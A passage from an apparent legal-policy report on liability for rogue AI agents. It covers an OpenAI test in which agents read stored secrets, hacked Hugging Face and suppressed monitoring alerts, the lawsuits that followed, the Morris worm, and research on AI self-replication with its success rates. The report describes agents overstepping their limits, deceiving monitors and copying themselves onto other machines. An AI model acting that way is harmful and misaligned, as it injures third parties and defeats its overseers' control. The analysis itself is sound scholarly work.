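On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 5:37 p.m. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took over the research cluster. A pause under the rule at about 12:30 would probably have prevented both. It is less clear that the rule would have applied on June 27, because it covers only the most severe alerts. In August, OpenAI was still working out which behavior belonged in which category, who must take part in a response, and who may stop a run or approve a restart.

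OpenAI has also given outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught this incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself. But the point is sound, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so a pre-release test would not have examined it.

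In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. These organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models undermine the controls on them. The team may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing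 OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Both projects study the models and how OpenAI tests them, so neither is likely to explain why the staff on call let the run continue in June.

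## The lawsuits against OpenAI and the law against blaming the AI

OpenAI's statement that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed" would not work as a defense to a civil suit in California. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm by itself. In September, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, and in November the State of California did the same. The section helps them less than its wording suggests, because it removes only that defense and they must still prove their claims.

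### The defense that California removed

The California Legislature passed the section in 2025 as AB 316. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant cannot raise as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The definition of AI is broad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), took it to include search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models. In the payroll case, the section would apply to the company that sold the agent, the company that trained its model and the firm that used it.

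Defendants keep their other defenses, and the section expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Suppose the customer whose payroll was late sues the company that sold the agent. The company cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent itself decided to switch off the server. It can still argue that the server's disk would have failed that night anyway, that no careful developer would have expected a payroll server to sit idle for three weeks, or that the engineer should never have handed over an administrator's password.

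The version the committee considered in spring 2025 did not list these surviving defenses. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and user error and could impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability, but it also quoted another committee's view that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. In September, Senate amendments clarified which defenses and evidence would remain, according to the California Legislature's summary. The final text lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability, so it seems to allow part of what the quoted committee expected the bill to prohibit. A developer can't argue that the system acted on its own, but can argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. Much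 of the same evidence would support both arguments, and judges will have to separate them.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The committee described the forbidden argument as theoretical, and said that nobody appeared to have used it in California and that it would probably have failed. The law firm Baker Botts also thinks courts would have reached the same result without the statute. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, complained that the bill limited what defendants could argue but did not settle where and when plaintiffs could sue. The group was defending its industry, but its criticism fits the OpenAI cases well.

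### Air Canada's chatbot

Supporters of the bill had one example of a company that tried an argument like the one the bill would forbid. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the site gave the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

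In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal wrote that "it should be obvious to Air Canada that it is responsible" for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

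Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money. Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at the airline knew what the chatbot had written. The chatbot was also doing its assigned job of answering customers' questions about fares, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a company that their instructions never mentioned. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is useful mainly as an illustration of how little patience a judge may have with a company that denies responsibility for its software.

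### Two suits over one breach

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit parent on September 29. CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

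California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, allows the owner of a computer to sue an intruder. LASST did not own any of the computers, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a plaintiff who has lost money or property ask a court to stop a business practice that is unfair or that violates another law. LASST argues that the breach violated the computer crime law.

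California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses it of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. Press accounts of his complaint mention no claim under the computer crime law.

| | LASST | State of California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | September 29, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
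| Claims | Unfair competition, through a breach of the computer crime law and through unfair practices | Public nuisance; unfair competition, through misleading the public |
| Remedies sought | Court orders restricting OpenAI, and legal fees, but no damages | Court orders to change its practices, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation |
| OpenAI's reply | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified |

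Neither suit has produced a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. Bonta wrote in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

LASST has to show that it was harmed before a court will consider what OpenAI did. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, campaigners and the public about the breach instead of working on other projects. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it has spent resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it did not spend them preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's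 ordinary work, so no resources were diverted.

LASST relies on section 1714.46, which covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and did nothing to LASST directly. A court might accept LASST's staff time as an indirect harm, or it might decide that the legislature meant only the person who was hacked.

### Proving that OpenAI knew

The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes access to it. LASST must prove that knowledge, whereas a defense is something the defendant raises to escape liability. Taking away a defense therefore doesn't remove LASST's need to prove knowledge. Suppose one law banned knowingly transporting stolen goods, and another stopped van owners from arguing that a self-driving van drove itself. If the police found stolen televisions in her van, an owner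 couldn't blame the van, but she could still argue that she didn't know what it was carrying.

LASST alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

Several of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written that while breaking into a competitor's server for the company, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But American law has generally not treated software as an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The committee that backed section 1714.46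 took the same view, calling AI systems "tools used by human beings". On that view, an AI system has no knowledge that a court could attribute to the company. To show that OpenAI knew about the hacking, LASST would have to treat the agents as something closer to employees, even though it would have to treat them as tools to show that OpenAI did the hacking.

In its August ruling for Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit attributed the access to the user because the user's computer had contacted Amazon's. It also rejected Amazon's claim under this California law. The ruling helps LASST because OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the same reasoning suggests that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. But it also hurts LASST, because a court that regards the agents as tools has little reason to accept their written reasoning as proof of what the company knew. The San Francisco court does not have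 to follow a federal court's reading of a state law, though it may find it persuasive.

The law against blaming the AI leaves people to answer for what it did. LASST says OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Its evidence comes largely from the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. LASST points to the missing filters, the tasks the agents could not solve as intended, and the decision to restart the test in July despite the warnings of May and June.

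OpenAI could answer that this shows only that it knew its sandbox was faulty, and that nobody there knew about the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. On July 17, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe, which would be an odd question from a company that knew it was the intruder. OpenAI could also point out that Robert Morris meant his 1988 worm to enter other people's computers, even though it spread much further than he had planned.

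LASST might reply that OpenAI did not have to know which computers its agents would enter, only that they would enter somebody's. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a store of software packages, in May, and one of them got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. If anyone at OpenAI knew about either incident before the July restart, LASST's case would be much stronger. The public learned of both only after July.

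What OpenAI's staff knew was also spread across different teams. Some American courts have combined what different employees know and treated the total as the company's knowledge, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but others have been wary of doing so. Even if a court combined everything OpenAI's staff knew, the total would not include the attack on Hugging Face unless it also included the earlier break-ins.

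Willful blindness requires more than carelessness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI left the agents' reasoning unread, but it says its monitoring had concentrated on coding, which would make this an oversight. LASST would need a message or a witness showing that somebody chose not to look because of what they might find. Proof that OpenAI had deliberately erased the message board when it rebuilt the package store would come close to showing this.

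Based on the public evidence, LASST will probably struggle to prove that OpenAI violated the computer crime law. It may do better with its other claim, that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving outsiders to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, because a business practice can be unfair even if nobody intended the harm. OpenAI might object that a claim this broad would let judges design its safety program.

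One injunction LASST wants raises the same difficulty. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, including through its agents. A second breach that nobody at OpenAI noticed might not violate it. The order could still change OpenAI's behavior, because a company under an injunction has more reason to check what its agents do and will find it harder to claim surprise. Whitmer told Lotz that the aim is to make OpenAI and its competitors change how they develop their systems.

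### What the state has to prove

The knowledge problem is easier for Bonta. His office, the California Department of Justice, accuses OpenAI in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI could have known of that danger even if no one had heard that agents were inside Hugging Face. Nuisance law probably requires no more knowledge than that. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

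The June alert, which mattered little under the computer crime law, is good evidence here. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and Bonta can use that too. Some of those agents reached other organizations' employee records, with names, birth dates and addresses. The number does not show how serious most of the incidents were or how many came before July, and incidents that OpenAI discovered only afterwards cannot prove what it knew at the time.

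*California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the breach the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This reply might persuade a regulator to write rules for the whole industry, but it is risky in court. Foreseeability is one of the defenses that section 1714.46 preserved, and OpenAI can hardly call the problem unforeseeable if every major lab had identified it before July.

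OpenAI has a better argument that the breach was not a *public* nuisance. Lead paint endangered children across whole counties, while the July attack hit one company and some of its users, so the state would have to rely on the other incidents and on the threat of worse ones. Bonta has warned that agents could hack into the power grid, but a possible attack is weaker proof of a nuisance than lead paint already in people's homes.

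The claim that OpenAI misled the public does not require proof of intent, because a statement can break the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI promised safety and security while building models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the programs that monitor them. OpenAI can argue that it was not obviously hiding its failures, since some of his evidence comes from its own publications, including an October report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But that report appeared three months after the breach, so it couldn't have corrected anything the public believed in July.

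The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents at $2,500 each, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, and a million had, the total would be $2.5 billion. The order to surrender profits is just as uncertain, because OpenAI never sold the research model that most of the agents ran on. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) describes the request as covering money from the high-risk parts of the business, and someone would have to determine which parts those are.

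OpenAI's documents may matter more for accountability than the money. Bonta subpoenaed the company in late September, during a formal investigation that his office had announced in August (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He says in his complaint that OpenAI responded mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents. Now that he has sued, he can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce more, and he can question employees under oath. Unless the parties settle first, the public may learn more from testimony about why the run continued in June than from the verdict.

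### Regulators elsewhere

Other officials are using powers they already have. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and on September 28 he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers. Consumer protection law does not fit the breach well, since Hugging Face was not a customer that OpenAI had deceived. Four nonprofits are also testing how far existing law reaches. On November 12, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI businesses under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking a freeze on the most advanced models (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)).

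Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed breaches by their agents. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act.

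The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The lawyers have a strong argument that it covers the unreleased research model, which ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and attacking a real company's servers looks like such testing in effect, though OpenAI had planned a test inside a sandbox. If the lawyers are right, a company could have fewer duties under the Act for a dangerous model that it keeps in the laboratory than for a less dangerous one that it sells, which may have seemed sensible when an unreleased model could not reach anyone outside.

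### Whether existing law reaches developers

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the developers of the models. The opposing view is that ordinary law already covers AI agents. "No law has an AI exemption," the privacy group EPIC said when Florida sued over ChatGPT (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The committee that considered AB 316 wrote that existing principles give courts a framework for allocating liability to the responsible humans, but conceded that unpredictable systems might strain ideas such as causation and fault. Both sides can be partly right, because a law may apply to AI and still give the injured person no claim against the developer.

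The car rental businesses that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion had contracts with PocketOS, so they could complain to PocketOS. They presumably had none with Anthropic, which had developed the model. California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no special relationship. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Product liability law usually requires an injury or damage to property, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Section 1714.46 would not help the rental businesses, because Anthropic could argue, without blaming the agent, that it owed them no duty.

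This gap is partly deliberate. Without such a rule, a developer whose model runs in thousands of products could face claims from every customer of every company that used it carelessly. In the PocketOS case, other companies could easily have prevented the loss. The gap is harder to defend where only the developer can fix the problem. If training has made a model likely to use any credential it finds, a small company that rents the model cannot retrain it and may not learn of the tendency until it loses data. A developer that knew of the tendency and did not warn its customers should be held responsible, whether or not the people who lost money had a contract with it.

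The OpenAI cases are simpler in this respect because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. The gap is in laws that require a particular state of mind. The committee cited *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, an essay in which the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest judging AI systems by objective standards, so that a case does not depend on finding an intention in a machine. For the breach, a court would then consider whether OpenAI ran its test with reasonable care, and the decision to let the run continue on June 27 would be central. Courts already consider that question in negligence claims. Hugging Face is the company best placed to bring such a claim, but it had not done so when LASST filed its suit.

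## Programs that copy themselves: from the Morris worm to AI agents

Long before anyone built an AI agent, American courts dealt with a program that went further than its maker intended. In the fall of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how poorly protected the computers on the internet were. A worm is software that spreads by itself, using each machine it reaches to send copies to others. The Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes what he planned and what went wrong.

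Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies would slow a computer down and reveal the worm, so the worm checked for an existing copy before adding another. Morris worried that other programmers would keep the worm out by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway one in every seven times a computer reported having one. He expected the extra copies to disappear whenever someone shut the computer down, which typically happened every week or two.

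But Morris badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check each computer. If they checked a machine seven times a week, it would pick up about one extra copy before the next shutdown, but at seven hundred checks a day, it would pick up about a hundred daily.

Morris released the worm on November 2 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris had written the worm, but he could not stop it once it was loose. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. The cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

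### What Morris had to intend

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the same law that Amazon later used against Perplexity. The section he was convicted under punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access.

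The court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version of the law put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and put that word only before the access. Congress had raised the standard to protect people who access someone else's computer by accident, which Morris had not done.

Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorization, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had designed the worm to enter machines where he had no account, by exploiting bugs and guessing passwords, and it upheld his conviction. The trial judge had sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision.

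Congress has since rewritten the section, but one of its offenses still covers intentional access that causes damage, even if the intruder did not intend the damage. *Cybercrime's Scope* (Kerr, 2003) cites a 1996 appeal in which another defendant made Morris's argument about damage under a later version of the law and also lost.

### What the tests show

To copy itself, an AI agent has to put a model's weights on another computer, along with the software that lets the model act, and start them running there. Researchers have mostly tested whether systems can do this when told to, not whether they would try it unprompted.

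In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model from Meta had produced working copies of itself in 50 percent of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90 percent. In a 2025 follow-up, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded in 70 percent of trials. The models didn't have to break into anything in either study, because the researchers had already given them access to the machine they needed.

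The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, also from 2025, divided self-replication into 20 kinds of task, such as obtaining computing power and getting a model running on it. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of them. But a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts would have about an even chance of passing. The institute also tested the tasks separately, so a high score did not show that a model could do them all in a row. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described combining such abilities reliably in the real world as beyond current systems.

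Three months later, a model did combine them in a laboratory. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a server, install a working AI model there and check that it answered. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, and Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, in 2 of 36. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, because their developers keep their weights private.

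Some of the Qwen models copied themselves. One small enough to run on a single processor succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. In a separate demonstration, it passed through four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and ended the experiment after the third copy.

The researchers also made the task easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defenses and a processor powerful enough to run the model, and it stored its login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers supplied each target's address. Outside the laboratory, a copy would have to find such machines itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

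As a rough example, suppose a copy has a one-in-three chance of taking over each suitable machine it finds. The number of copies will grow only if each copy finds more than three such machines, on average, before someone shuts it down. Otherwise the chain dies out, even if a single run looks impressive.

The newest results suggest that suitable machines may become easier to find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested replication for Anthropic on cheaper and more varied hardware. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that a model called GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on all eight machines of an isolated network in four runs out of five, and on seven machines in the fifth. The researchers also set up fifteen television boxes by hand, costing $55 each, to run a mid-sized model together.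 The model would have taken about 17 minutes to write a page of text.

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that these tests were also simplified, with some security steps removed. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They also expected that copies on household devices would spread slowly, perhaps doubling every few days, but would be hard to shut down because no central machine runs them.

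Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) were more skeptical in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which also appeared in October. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflicted. Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025, and later results have made the rating out of date. Their complaint that artificial tests may not predict real-world behavior still applies to all of those later results.

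There is less evidence on whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though measured ability had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. In another 2025 study, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them control of a computing cluster. That result is a reason to be careful about what an agent can access, but it does not show that agents generally tend to try to spread.

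Developers' rules now give replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously, but dropped this trigger from its 2026 policy. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release. The companies may have had good reasons, but they made these changes while models' measured ability to replicate was rising, and the changes leave more of the work of managing the risk to whoever runs the model.

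### One agent and two copies

Suppose a hotelier asks an agent to compare the prices of ten thousand rooms by Monday. The agent runs on her computer, using a model she downloaded, and she gives it a payment card with a $200 limit. The work goes slowly, so the agent rents a server with the card and starts a copy of itself there. On Sunday, with the rental about to run out, the server copy breaks into a computer at a dental clinic and starts another copy. The clinic copy keeps collecting room prices and uses so much of the computer's capacity that the clinic's appointment system fails.

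| | Who authorized it? | Who can stop it? | Who can be found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The hotelier | The hotelier | The hotelier |
| Server copy | Arguably the hotelier | The hosting company, or the hotelier if she learns of it | The hotelier, through her card |
| Clinic copy | Nobody | The clinic, if it notices | The hotelier, but only if the server's records survive |

It is debatable whether the hotelier authorized the copy on the server. She allowed the agent to spend money on the job, and renting a server is an ordinary expense, but she probably did not imagine she was paying for a second agent that would keep working after she closed her laptop. Stopping the original does not stop the copy, and she may not know the copy exists.

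Because the hotelier chose a downloaded model, nobody can cut off all three agents at once. A company could have done so if the agents had depended on a model it ran on its own computers. OpenAI had this kind of control during the Hugging Face breach because its agents were running on its own machines.

The clinic copy is the hardest to trace. A technician might find that the intruder came from a rented server, but the hosting company may no longer know who was renting it that night. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law has to establish which AI caused a harm before anyone can answer for it, and that this is unusually difficult when agents can copy, split, merge and vanish. The clinic would mostly want to know whose agent it was, but it can learn that only by tracing the copies back. If the records of each step have a 90 percent chance of surviving, an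 investigator has about an 81 percent chance of tracing two steps, but only 35 percent for ten and 12 percent for twenty.

### Where Morris's reasoning stops

If the hotelier had told her agent to break into other people's computers, the *Morris* decision would count heavily against her. She would have intended the access, so it would not matter that she expected three copies and got three thousand, or that she meant the clinic no harm. Having rented the server legally would not excuse the break-in either, just as Morris's accounts at three universities did not entitle him to enter computers elsewhere.

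But she asked only for room prices. No person intended any access to the clinic's computer, and the court's reasoning depends on intended access. According to the Senate report the court relied on, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, so even a very careless hotelier would probably escape this law. A prosecutor who tried to treat the agent's goal as hers would meet the same difficulty as the nonprofit suing OpenAI, since American law generally treats software as a tool. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) warns of this danger that laws based on intention might immunize the use of AI programs.

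Her guilt could depend on what she knew. Suppose she knew the agent had broken into a stranger's computer every weekend for a month, and she ran it again unchanged. Criminal law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain, so a prosecutor could reasonably argue that she intended this break-in. If she knew only that it happened now and then, she was reckless, which falls short of the intent the law requires for unauthorized access.

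The clinic might do better by suing her for negligence, though it would still have to find her. A court would then consider whether a reasonable person would have left an agent running all weekend with a payment card and an open internet connection. Ayres and Balkin favor this kind of objective standard.

### Credentials that a copy can leave behind

An identity credential is meant to make an AI agent's owner easier to find. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of how the agent normally behaves, a secret key, and a signed delegation that ties the agent to a human owner for a limited time. A hosting company could check the credential before renting out a server, and a public registry would show whether it was still valid.

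A perfect copy has the same model fingerprint and behavior as the original, so neither distinguishes the two. If the copy also takes the key, other people will see a single agent, and revoking its credential will shut out both. A copy without the key has no credential to revoke. The copy didn't need a credential to get into the clinic's computer anyway, because it broke in. Revocation also leaves the agent running, and only businesses that check the registry will know to stop dealing with it.

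Credentials would therefore have been most useful when the agent rented the server. The hosting company could have required a delegation that explicitly allowed a second agent, and the hotelier would have had to decide whether she wanted one. This works only if nearly all hosting companies require it, since the agent could otherwise rent from one that doesn't. An agent might also use credentials it has found, as OpenAI's agents did with those of Hugging Face's users. The record would then point to an innocent person, who could end up in a moral crumple zone.

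*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring deployers to register every copy as the agent makes it. Agents copy themselves too quickly for a person to approve each copy, so the deployer would write the policy in advance. The rules could also make the deployer liable for unregistered copies and require registered agents to report any they meet. Under such a rule, the hotelier would be liable even though the clinic copy had dropped its credential. This improves on credentials alone and would give deployers a reason to prevent copying. Enforcement would still depend on tracing the copy to her, and *Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that an unregistered copy "stands outside every legal loop".

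An agent can also keep running after its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a technical standard meant to keep a named person attached to each agent when this happens, and compares the standard to laws against abandoning animals.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Animals are an obvious comparison for AI agents because they can do harm that nobody ordered. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has developed the Canine Agentic Framework with Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how firmly they are tied to a responsible person or organization.

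| | Has an owner | Has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) compares AI systems to dogs and wild animals. Owners are responsible for what their dogs do, whether Pomeranians or pit bulls, but the law regulates pit bulls more closely. The comparison draws on medieval English law, under which people tolerated foxes and killed wolves. Farrar describes the Hugging Face breach as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong, because the agents had an owner, which two plaintiffs have already sued. The agents were closer to pit bulls that their owner had failed to secure.

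The classes describe an agent's situation more than the agent itself. The same program counts as a dog on the hotelier's computer and as something close to a wolf at the clinic. If her liability ended when the program became a wolf, she would benefit from losing track of it.

A more recent animal law avoids this problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was not at fault. Under the Act, someone who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one. By analogy, the hotelier would still be the keeper of the clinic copy and have to compensate the clinic. A new law would need to specify that the clinic does not become the keeper just by having the copy on its computer.

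*The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises an objection to its own idea, which is that a user can hardly know that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves rarely and at random. Under the Act, a dog's keeper is generally liable without fault only if the keeper knew of the trait that made the dog dangerous, but a tiger's keeper is liable even without that knowledge. It therefore matters a great deal which agents the law treats like tigers. Replication tests could help decide this, because a regulator could list any model that copied itself onto other machines in a test, and users could consult the list.

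But ordinary users would face claims they could not pay, while the developer, who knows far more about the model, would not be a keeper. Compulsory insurance would help pay those claims. Where the developer runs the model on its own computers, the law could also treat the developer as a second keeper, because it can cut the agent off.

None of this helps if nobody can find the agent's keeper. Medieval people killed the wolves, and the clinic can at least wipe its computer. A wider effort to shut such agents down might meet resistance, since *Agent Inheritance Protocol* predicts that people will defend some ownerless agents, as they have defended mustangs but not feral pigs. Weinstock would rather domesticate the agents. For instance, a bank's website could refuse any agent without a "collar" identifying its owner. The collar is an identity credential and has the same limits.

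Weinstock also mentions the suggestion that AI systems may one day need legal personhood so that people can sue them. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. The clinic copy has no such officeholder. A judgment against it would be worth nothing to the clinic unless the copy had money that someone could seize.

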